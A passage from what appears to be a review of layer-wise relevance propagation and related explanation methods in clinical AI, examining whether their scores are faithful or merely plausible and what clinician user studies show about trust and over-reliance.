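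Their results also show why a model's accuracy needs checking before anyone reads its explanations. Before the team rebalanced the data, the logistic regression had an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.0. A model that predicts that everyone will attend would get the same figures in a dataset where 80% of patients attend, if attendance is the class being scored. The leading variable is the patient's count of missed appointments. If that count includes the appointment being predicted, the model has been given part of the answer, and both explanation methods would correctly rank the count first.

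Other researchers try to suggest what a clinic should change. *Counterfactual Prescriptions via Hierarchical ML for Missed Chemotherapy Appointment Prevention* (Rajabzadeh, 2025) uses 1.8 million appointments at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The system first predicts which appointments patients will cancel and then which of the others they will miss. It also suggests counterfactual changes meant to prevent a missed visit. These suggestions are closer to what a scheduler needs to know than a list of signed scores, but a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the actual risk.

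Hospitals already use no-show predictions in routine scheduling. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model from the software company Epic that runs at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and uses 22 variables about the appointment and the patient's history. Schedulers may respond to a high risk by overbooking, contacting the patient, prioritizing follow-up appointments or documenting repeated no-shows, so the same score can lead to a helpful phone call in one clinic and a double-booked slot in another. The researchers compared predicted and observed no-show rates within subgroups of patients. This comparison can show whether the model overestimates the risk for a subgroup, but not which patients received phone calls.

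A hospital that adopts such a model also has to check it on its own patients. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* evaluated a model in 12 community clinics in north Texas, using predictions that the scheduling software produced automatically. The study measured accuracy and calibration separately by race and ethnicity. It grouped cancelled appointments with attended ones, whereas Rajabzadeh's system predicts cancellations separately. A manager therefore needs to know how a no-show is defined for each model before comparing their results or explanations.

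NIHR ARC-GM, a health research collaboration in Manchester, is studying how hospital staff can use a no-show model built into their electronic patient records. Patients miss about 8% of outpatient appointments across England's National Health Service, far fewer than in Bogotá. Even if a model placed 73% of these no-shows in the 30% of appointments it ranked as highest risk, as the Bogotá network did on average, only about 19% of the patients in that group would miss their appointments. Reminding everyone in the group would be reasonable, but double-booking them all would overcrowd the waiting room, since about four in five would come.

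## Agreement with medical knowledge in clinical tools

Clinical studies of LRP rarely test whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they describe the network. More often, a doctor judges whether the highest-scoring variables make medical sense. This tests plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what experts already believe. An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both.

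Suppose that a sepsis network simply adds up four contributions, so its real reasons are easy to see. One of them is a shortcut. Staff send urgent samples to the night laboratory, and the network has learned to treat this as a warning sign. The table compares the real contributions for one patient with another set of scores that has the same total:

| Variable | Doctor expects | Real contribution | Other scores |
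|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | higher risk | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Low albumin | higher risk | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fever | higher risk | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sample sent to night laboratory | no effect | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sum | – | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The doctor agrees with two of the four real contributions and with all four of the other scores, so the explanation that misrepresents the network and hides the shortcut would score higher on a plausibility test.

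A doctor's judgment of whether relevance scores are plausible depends on the network, the scores and the doctor's own knowledge. An implausible score suggests a problem with the network if other tests have shown that the scores are faithful, or a problem with the scores if the network is known to be sound. Most clinical studies have established neither, so the source of the problem remains unclear.

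### Therapy choice in metastatic breast cancer

Yang and colleagues trained their network on 1,048 patients and tested it on 150. It predicted the prescribed therapy with an AUROC of 0.828 and an accuracy of 76.2%. A simpler network, which received the average of each patient's past events instead of their sequence, reached 0.806 and 71.5%, a difference in accuracy of seven test patients.

The researchers report that they evaluated the explanations with clinical experts and found that the relevant features largely agreed with clinical knowledge and guidelines. But they don't describe how the experts evaluated the explanations, how many took part or which scores they rejected. They give figures for only one clinician, who re-evaluated 69 therapy choices rather than the explanations. The researchers also calculated scores for correctly predicted classes, so the comparison apparently leaves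 out the roughly 36 test patients whose therapy the network predicted incorrectly, for whom a strange reason would be most useful.

Many of the frequent reasons do make sense. Young age, a fast-growing tumour and metastases in the liver or lungs counted toward chemotherapy, while positive oestrogen receptors counted toward antihormone therapy. Other reasons need more help:

- A complete remission of metastases was the second most frequent reason from the treatment history for chemotherapy. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a hint of progressing cancer, although a remission means that the metastases have disappeared.
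- Lung metastases counted toward chemotherapy, which they explain as a sign of late-stage disease. In two patients, first lesions in the lungs counted toward antihormone therapy, which they explain as a sign of early-stage disease. The table describes these lesions as being of "unclear dignity", a literal translation of a German term meaning that nobody yet knew whether they were malignant.
- More than 20% progesterone-positive cells counted toward chemotherapy in eight patients, while a positive progesterone receptor status counted toward antihormone therapy in 31. They don't comment on this conflict.

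Each interpretation could be right. A remission, for example, shows that the patient had metastases. But if a lung lesion can support either therapy, finding it on the list doesn't test anything.

The list for patient A, a woman whose predicted probability of antihormone therapy was 0.754, also omits hundreds of inputs. Its 13 scores add up to 0.950, so if the rule conserved the probability, the omitted inputs must add up to −0.196. That is more evidence against antihormone therapy than any single listed entry provides. The experts couldn't judge those omitted inputs from the list.

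### What menopause shows about the scores

Patient A's scores include 0.160 for being in the oldest age group and −0.057 for being postmenopausal. The network gave Patient B a 0.916 probability of chemotherapy. Patient B was in the youngest age group but postmenopausal, and being postmenopausal scored 0.024 for chemotherapy. Yang and colleagues conclude from these two patients that being postmenopausal always supports chemotherapy, and that this agrees with clinical knowledge and guidelines.

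Two patients are too few to justify the word "always". The researchers had 150 test patients and could have counted how often the score pointed each way, but they don't report such a count. Being postmenopausal isn't among the ten most frequent reasons for either therapy.

The researchers also don't cite a guideline for the claim, and there is good reason to doubt it. Aromatase inhibitors, one of the main types of antihormone drug, work in women after menopause, while younger women need additional treatment to suppress their ovaries. If menopause mattered on its own, it would probably make antihormone therapy easier to prescribe. The claim also fits poorly with the researchers' explanation for the age score, that doctors are cautious about giving older patients chemotherapy because of its side effects. Nearly all older women are postmenopausal, so the two explanations imply opposite treatment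 preferences for much the same group.

The scores are less contradictory than the explanations. For patient A, old age and postmenopausal status together contribute 0.103 toward antihormone therapy. The small negative part may come only from the correlation between the two variables, or from the biases the formula leaves out.

Someone who has seen the negative score can also easily think of a medical reason for it, but the opposite score would have been just as easy to explain. Chemotherapy can bring on early menopause, so menopause in a young woman may be a sign of earlier chemotherapy and a more aggressive disease, which would fit patient B well.

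### Early warning of acute critical illness

In the Danish early-warning study, doctors helped build the model and judge its explanations. Lauritsen and colleagues used the hospital records of 66,288 adults from four municipalities, covering 2012 to 2017, to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury with a temporal convolutional network. This type of network slides small filters along a patient's timeline, and each filter can use only the current and earlier hours. Higher layers skip some hours, which lets them look further back. The input is 24 hourly averages for each of 33 measurements.

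| Illness | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 hours before | Average precision at onset | Average precision 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The researchers kept all of each patient's admissions in the same part of the data, so the network could not score well by recognising patients from its training data.

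Specialists in emergency medicine chose the 33 measurements, partly to make the explanations easier to discuss. In an earlier version of the paper, Lauritsen and colleagues add that they preferred frequently recorded measurements with known correlations to acute critical illness. The published version omits this preference, but it matters for judging the explanations. If doctors have already removed every measurement without a known connection to the illness, even ten drawn at random from the rest will look reasonable.

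During development, Lauritsen and colleagues repeatedly discussed results with clinicians from an emergency department. They say they did this to make sure the models learned at least some correlations that medicine already accepts. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes the final agreement with medical knowledge weaker evidence, because the team could keep adjusting the model until the two agreed. They write that specialists then inspected the explanations to assess their quality, but they don't report how many specialists there were, what they looked for or what they concluded.

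Some of the agreement follows from the definitions of the illnesses. The researchers defined acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine by 26.5 µmol/l within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level within a week. The two measurements with the highest average relevance for kidney injury were creatinine and the estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Rising creatinine is a useful early sign, but its high relevance mostly confirms that the network learned the definition.

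The label for acute lung injury was the start of treatment with a breathing mask, because the blood-oxygen measurements needed for a better definition weren't available. Fast breathing tops that list, and it is also a reason to start the treatment. The network may therefore be predicting what staff will do, much as the breast cancer network predicts what doctors will prescribe.

### What a large red dot means

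Lauritsen and colleagues use the w² rule in the first layer, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs by their weights alone, so pulse gets the same share at 60 as at 160. The propagation rules therefore don't support reading a large red dot for pulse on the ward display as a sign that the high pulse raised the risk.

The readings matter indirectly, because they determine which neurons are active. But the display combines two separate facts, that the pulse was high and that the active neurons have large weights on pulse, and the clinician infers the connection between them. A normal reading can also get a large dot if the active neurons have large weights on it. Doctors will usually find the display convincing, because they expect a large red dot next to "pulse" in a patient with sepsis.

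The researchers chose the positive-only rule for the other layers to get simpler explanations. The rule also hides evidence against an alarm, which removes many of the scores that a doctor might have disputed.

### Withdrawal in paediatric intensive care

In *FIR-LSTM*, Song, Patel and colleagues (2025) also tested some of their explanations against the network. Children in intensive care who receive sedatives or opioids for a long time can develop withdrawal symptoms when staff reduce or stop the drugs. Withdrawal affects up to 65% of those who receive the drugs for more than five days. Their LSTM network predicts withdrawal in the next four hours using data from the previous 24 hours, divided into six four-hour periods with 66 variables each.

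The data came from 2,100 patients at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., of whom 420 were in the test set. The AUROC was 0.83. The team described the network's performance as stable when tested on 400 patients from July 2023 to January 2025. However, with the alarm threshold set to catch 80% of withdrawal periods, the share of periods without withdrawal that triggered a false alarm rose from 29% to 41%. The F1 score hardly changed, but only because withdrawal was more common among the later patients (34% of periods compared with 23%), which raises the F1 score.

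LRP ranked temperature, heart rate and blood pressure highest, and gave moderate relevance to earlier withdrawal episodes and drug doses. The team writes that this ranking matches clinical expectations, since extreme vital signs may indicate stress or withdrawal. The ranking also partly reflects how the outcome was defined, because the bedside score that defines withdrawal counts a temperature above 37.8 °C as a sign.

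To check the ranking, the researchers shuffled one variable at a time among the test cases and measured how much worse the predictions became. They did not shuffle temperature, heart rate or blood pressure. Instead, they chose three variables that can only increase over time, because the results would be easier to interpret:

| Shuffled variable | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Time on the sedative midazolam | 0.81 |
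| Number of previous four-hour periods | 0.77 |
| Number of previous periods with withdrawal | 0.57 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so shuffling the count of earlier withdrawal periods removes most of the network's ability to predict. Yet this is one of the variables that LRP scored as only moderately relevant. Song and colleagues conclude that the tests support the LRP ranking, but the tests show only that the three variables matter. Without results for the vital signs, they can't confirm that the vital signs belong at the top of the ranking. The large effect of earlier withdrawal suggests that the ranking may be wrong.

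The comparison is somewhat unfair to LRP. Each vital sign enters the network several times, as a minimum, a maximum and an average, so its variables together may matter more than any single count. Shuffling also creates impossible histories, such as a count that falls from one period to the next. A simple way to settle the question would be to shuffle all the temperature variables together, then all the heart-rate variables, and compare the results with the 0.57.

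The scaling of the inputs may explain why vital signs ranked highest. The team rescaled each variable so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. A normal temperature falls between the two and can always receive relevance, but a child with no earlier withdrawal has a count of 0, so that variable gets a relevance score of 0. When scores are averaged over many children, vital signs would then look important partly because every child has them.

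If the network relies mainly on earlier withdrawal, its usefulness also changes. It makes its first prediction once it has 24 hours of data after a child comes off the ventilator. The median time from coming off the ventilator to the first withdrawal episode was five hours, and three quarters of first episodes came within 28 hours. For most of these children, the network can therefore only predict whether withdrawal will continue or return. A nurse who saw temperature and heart rate at the top of a list would have no reason to suspect this.

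### Formulas that lose relevance

Song and colleagues write that their method conserves relevance at every step, but two of their formulas don't. An LSTM keeps a memory value *c* and produces its output *h* by passing this value through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying the result by an output gate *o*. The usual LRP rule gives all the relevance of *h* to the memory and none to the gate. Song and colleagues instead use

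R(c) = R(h) · o · (1 − tanh²(c))

The factor after R(h) is the slope of *h* with respect to *c*, which belongs in a gradient calculation. The gate is between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is never above 1, so some relevance is always lost. With a gate of 0.5, only 21% of the relevance gets through when the memory value is 1, and only 0.5% when it is 3.

The next step divides the remaining relevance between the old memory and the new information from the current period, in proportion to their contributions. The new information's share is multiplied by the input gate, which is also between 0 and 1. If the memory value is 1, both gates are 0.5 and the two contributions are equal, the old memory gets 10.5% of the original relevance, the new information gets 5.25%, and the other 84% is lost.

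If every variable lost the same proportion of its relevance, the ranking would not change, but the loss depends on the patient, the period and the memory unit. It is greatest when a memory value is far from zero, as it probably would be in a unit that has built up strong evidence over several periods. A running count of withdrawal episodes could work like this, and its relevance would then be too low, though this is a guess. The researchers could check it by recalculating the scores with the usual rule.

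Relevance passed back through earlier outputs also shrinks at each step, which favours recent periods. Song and colleagues found that recent measurements had more relevance, and the shuffling results here give this finding some support. Shuffling the count of withdrawal periods in only the last four hours lowered the AUROC to 0.63, compared with 0.77 when the count was shuffled in the four hours before that. But the latest value of a running count includes all the earlier ones, so this result is weak evidence about temperature or heart rate.

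### Comparing scores with statistical tests

Slijepcevic and colleagues reduced the role of opinion in their gait study by comparing LRP scores with a statistical test of where the walking patterns of patients and healthy people differ. After they rescaled the six force signals to the same range, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the differences, compared with 0.61 before. One expert with more than ten years' experience also found the rescaled explanations clinically meaningful. Without rescaling, the network used almost only the vertical forces, which the researchers consider clinically unreasonable, yet it classified people about as accurately. Replacing the horizontal forces with zeros and retraining the models did not change their accuracy significantly either. The statistical test is less subjective than an expert's judgment, but it measures differences in the data,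 not whether the LRP scores are faithful to the network. A network can classify well without using every difference between patients and healthy people, so the explanations that looked wrong may have been faithful descriptions of a network that didn't need the horizontal forces.

### Errors and discoveries

In all four studies, the experts saw the scores first and then looked for reasons. Such reasons are easy to find in medicine, since most measurements are connected to most serious illnesses in some way. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) also cites earlier research that warns of confirmation bias when clinicians use explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses, who saw two different explanations for the same correct alert. One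 participant preferred the method whose reasons fitted what they already believed. As a group, the clinicians weren't very concerned that the explanations disagreed, provided the alert was right.

Researchers have to decide whether surprising scores are errors or discoveries. In the cancer survival model by Keyl and colleagues, gastritis counted as favourable. They suspect that this reflects record-keeping, because doctors who record a minor complaint are probably not dealing with an emergency. The thyroid hormone fT3 was the second most important variable in the model, and they suggest that it may matter more than clinicians currently recognise.

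Both suggestions are reasonable, but the scores don't distinguish the two cases. The researchers treated one as an artefact and the other as a possible finding because of what they already believed about gastritis and thyroid hormones. Because fT3 falls in many severe illnesses, it could simply indicate how sick a patient is. Lauritsen and colleagues similarly propose using LRP to discover unknown correlations, having developed their model to reproduce some known ones. No score can count as evidence against the method if researchers treat familiar scores as confirmation and unfamiliar ones as discoveries.

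Keyl and colleagues compared their results with records of 3,288 lung cancer patients in the United States. For the variables available in both datasets, the relationships between values and scores were very similar, with a correlation of 0.9. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but doctors in both countries may have the same recording habits. To find out whether gastritis is really favourable, researchers would need patients who had all been examined for it. They could also check whether fT3 still predicts survival among equally ill patients.

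Another response to surprising explanations is to constrain them to agree with medical knowledge. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used a relative of SHAP, which also scores pairs of variables, to explain a network that recommends insulin doses. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the team added their medical knowledge as constraints on how the scores are calculated, repeating the process until the experts were satisfied. This made the explanations more plausible but left the network unchanged. If the network uses a variable in a medically unreasonable way, the constraints could hide this from the doctor checking the dose.

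*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) argues that explanations can be useful even if they don't reproduce the model's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. But doctors can ask a colleague follow-up questions and learn over time when to trust that person. A plausible explanation that is unrelated to the network's reasoning will look equally good when the prediction is wrong, so it won't help the doctor notice the error.

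Researchers could make expert review much more informative by including decoys, such as another patient's scores or the same scores in random order. If half the explanations are real, and experts approve 90% of the real ones and 80% of the decoys, an approved explanation has only a 53% chance of being real. If the experts approved just 20% of the decoys, the chance would be 82%. It would also help if the experts wrote down the reasons they expected before seeing the scores, and if the sample included wrong predictions. None of the four studies reports any of these steps. Even a good result would show only that the scores contain medically sensible information about the patient, so the developers would still have to test the scores against the network.

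### Use in routine care

None of these studies reports an LRP-based tool in routine clinical use. Lauritsen et al. and Yang et al. used only past records, and Song et al. tested their network on later patients without showing its predictions to the staff treating them. Keyl et al. designed a "clinician's guide" that shows each patient's signed scores, but call their study a proof of concept. The Bogotá managers saw LRP results for missed appointments, but the programme paused before anyone evaluated the planned tool.

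The closest to clinical use is a laboratory system that predicts whether *E. coli* bacteria are susceptible to the antibiotic levofloxacin. *Evaluation of an adapted relative growth method by MALDI-TOF MS* (2026) uses LRP to find which parts of the laboratory measurements determined a neural network's classifications. The team put its best-performing model on a web platform connected to the laboratory's information system and used the platform to test predictions on new samples. They used LRP to analyse the model rather than to give a doctor reasons for a decision about a patient.

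Hospitals or software companies may use LRP without publishing anything about it. Explanations of this general kind are available to doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, who have been able to use the insulin system by He and colleagues since December 2022. They can open a list of the ten most important reasons for a recommended dose, and the constraints make those reasons agree with medical knowledge.

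## Whether explanations improve trust and decisions

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians measure at least five different outcomes:

- Stated trust is how far clinicians say they trust the model.
- Felt understanding is how well they think they understand the model or its explanation.
- Agreement is how often their decisions match the model's advice.
- Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.
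- Decision accuracy is how often their final decisions are correct.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose that a model gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and that a doctor chooses between two options, so overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision:

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
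|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| With explanation A | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94% | 78% |
| With explanation B | 74 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 80% | 88% |

With Explanation A, the doctor accepts almost every prediction. Agreement rises by 14 points, and stated trust would probably rise too, but the doctor makes two more mistakes. Explanation B prevents eight mistakes without changing the overall rate of agreement. A study that used only the 80 correct predictions would make A look better.

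In the top row, the doctor follows wrong advice ten times and rejects right advice ten times. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that real clinicians can harm patients both by accepting bad advice and by distrusting good advice.

### Clinicians who saw LRP

Few user studies have included LRP, and those used images rather than lists of patient variables. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. Only three appear to have used LRP in its ordinary form, while 20 used the heatmap method Grad-CAM.

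In the largest of the three studies, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see LRP heatmaps, LIME heatmaps or counterfactual images. A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The counterfactuals did better than both heatmaps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, so the result may not hold for doctors.

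In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020), ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists rated heatmaps from 13 methods on 60 retinal scans. They judged how relevant the highlighted areas looked, which is a test of plausibility. Deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP, was rated highest, with a median of 3.85 out of 5. In a study by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to every method they saw for finding prostate lesions, including a Bayesian version of LRP. Their main complaint was that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places.

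No comparable study seems to exist for signed LRP scores on a list of named variables, and the managers' feedback in Bogotá had no comparison group. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a review that discusses the Danish system by Lauritsen and colleagues, found that developers of early warning systems had focused on the models and had not explored how to communicate the output to clinicians. The best available evidence therefore comes from similar displays, especially those for SHAP and integrated gradients, whose lists of scores would look much the same to a nurse or doctor.

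### More trust, same decisions

Doctors can trust an explained system more without following its advice more closely. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. After each estimate, the physician saw a computer system's estimate and could revise their own. The system's estimate included an explanation for about half the patients, chosen at random for each physician.

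The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far a physician moved toward the system's figure:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A physician who starts at 60%, sees advice of 40% and revises to 54% has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.115). But at least seven months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, and those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without.

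The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some of them fictional, and the researchers had generated all its values at random. The extra trust therefore can't have come from learning anything true about the system. Some physicians questioned the factors, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice. A real explanation might have influenced their estimates more.

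In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between trust and accuracy. In their study, 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for and outlined them on the picture.

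| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone accounts for nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy was a further 0.9 points higher with the explanation, but that could be due to chance (P = 0.34) or practice, since the three phases always came in the same order. Yet adding the explanation raised the clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by an average of 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

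In the last phase, clinicians also trusted uncertain predictions (6.96 out of 10) as much as confident ones (6.95), even though the display showed them when the AI was uncertain. Their trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them. Over the two AI phases, average trust was 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't.

An accurate list of the model's main variables can even reduce trust. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024), 47 critical-care physicians saw predictions of bacteraemia, an infection of the blood, for three patients. One group saw the ten variables most important to the algorithm, many of which doctors don't normally use to predict bacteraemia. The other groups saw the measurements doctors usually check. Physicians who saw the algorithm's variables reported less trust (P = 0.05), but they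 agreed with its predictions about as often as the others did.

All the predictions were accurate, so the lower trust was undeserved. However, the comparison is an imperfect test of explanations, because the algorithm's list gave the variables' values without scores or directions, while the usual measurements came with their normal ranges, which may have made that screen more useful. The result still fits the problem with plausibility, since doctors can distrust a faithful list simply because it contains unfamiliar variables.

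### Why clinicians prefer lists of scores

The closest study to an LRP ward display is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), which used an LSTM network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians each reviewed five high-risk patients and saw three explanations per patient, in random order. Integrated gradients gave scores for the most important readings. A counterfactual showed which readings would have to change to bring the patient below the high-risk threshold. A rule listed conditions that were enough for a high-risk prediction, such as a respiratory rate above 20 combined with a heart rate above 92.

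The first three rows show average agreement with each statement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree):

| | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's own top-five list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

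Integrated gradients ranked first on every measure, but only by a small margin. When the clinicians rated each type of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. In Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 heart-care professionals also preferred a SHAP chart to counterfactuals and rules, mostly because they found it intuitive.

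Brown and colleagues did not include any wrong predictions. They took five high-risk records, altered some readings to raise the risk further, and had an expert confirm that the patients looked high-risk. Greater trust was therefore reasonable in all five cases, and the study can't show whether a good-looking explanation would also increase trust in a false alarm. The last row of the table shows that clinicians changed their minds about which readings mattered, but the study had no correct list to compare theirs with, so they may have just copied the display.

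The clinicians also approved of scores whose zero point had moved. The original reference was the median of 100 training records, but Brown and colleagues then standardised each patient's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If three readings raise the predicted risk by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 units, their average is 0.4 and the standardised scores are about 1.4, −0.6 and −0.8. The second and third readings then look protective even though they raised the risk.

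The shift may have been small in this study, since each patient had scores for 55 variables at many points in time and most were probably near zero. It could still have changed the sign of a weak score, and the screen included some weak scores because it also had to show every variable that the other two explanations used. The clinicians reported understanding the display, but the researchers didn't test whether they knew what a minus sign meant.

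Clinicians' own sense that they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood explanations better than they did.

### Two explanations for one alert

Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians and found that conflicting explanations hardly worried them, although such conflicts could confuse clinicians or make them distrust the model. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other explanation left that sign out. For another patient, both explanations included the right sign but ranked it differently.

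The clinicians treated the alert as a reason to examine the patient. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Three participants pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. Six cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations, although three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

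This attitude is sensible when someone can check the patient within minutes. It makes less sense for a manager who sees two conflicting reasons for a predicted no-show and has no patient to examine. The participants also knew that both alerts in the interviews were correct. Ward staff don't know in advance which alerts are correct, and in a system like the Danish one most early alarms would be false. A clinician who ignores a conflict because the alert is probably right could miss a sign that it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues did not test that situation.

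### When the advice is wrong

An explanation is most valuable when it helps a clinician reject a wrong prediction, but few of these studies could have detected this benefit:

| Study | Stated trust | Felt understanding | Agreement | Decision accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rahman and colleagues | interviews | interviews | no | no | no |
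| Katzburg and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | same as agreement | no |
| Laxar and colleagues | yes | no | weight on advice | no | not assessed |
| Chanda and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the melanoma study, clinicians accepted 4.8 percentage points more of the AI's wrong diagnoses after seeing explanations. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the true effect could be a small decrease or a substantial increase. The study found no evidence that explanations helped clinicians notice the AI's mistakes.

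In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), doctors also followed wrong predictions. Ten clinicians saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients would need a hospital bed, each explained by SHAP or one of two other methods. They followed the model in 86% of cases on average, and the more experienced clinicians did so more often. The wrong predictions seem to have involved borderline patients, for whom accepting the model's advice is more understandable. Because every prediction came with an explanation, the study can't show how much the explanations caused clinicians to follow the model.

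Larger experiments have also been discouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the failure wasn't due to a flawed attribution method. In an eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe.

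Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations improved overall performance, measured by how often participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. But it also lists this experiment among three that found signs of over-reliance or related biases. Haas and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists, who were more accurate with heatmaps but overruled the model's errors less often.

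These findings are compatible if the model is usually right. Suppose it is right for 90 of 100 patients, and explanations lead doctors to accept five more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. Doctors make three more correct decisions overall, but two more patients are harmed by model errors that a doctor would otherwise have caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of error is. A hospital that bought explanations to guard against the model's mistakes would find its doctors accepting more of those mistakes.

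The explanation can also be wrong when the advice is sound. In the insulin study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant.

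The researchers made the explanations for ten cases faulty by shuffling the contributions among the variables, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who reasonably became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation would have scored lower.

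### How mixed the results are

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The five positive studies include surveys of 295 physicians' and 86 radiographers' opinions about AI, and a study that didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part.

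That review covers research up to March 2023. Ud Din and colleagues searched until November 2025, though only for medical images. Their counts look much better until they reach safety:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Better with explanations | Worse | Mixed or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Decision-making | 34 | 23 | 1 | 10 |
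| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figures for decision-making are probably too high. One of the improvements counted comes from a study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation therefore added less than one percentage point. In addition, about two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

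Tests in real clinics are rare, and their results conflict. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues reported more accurate grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether patients did better.

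### Catching errors, learning and challenging a decision

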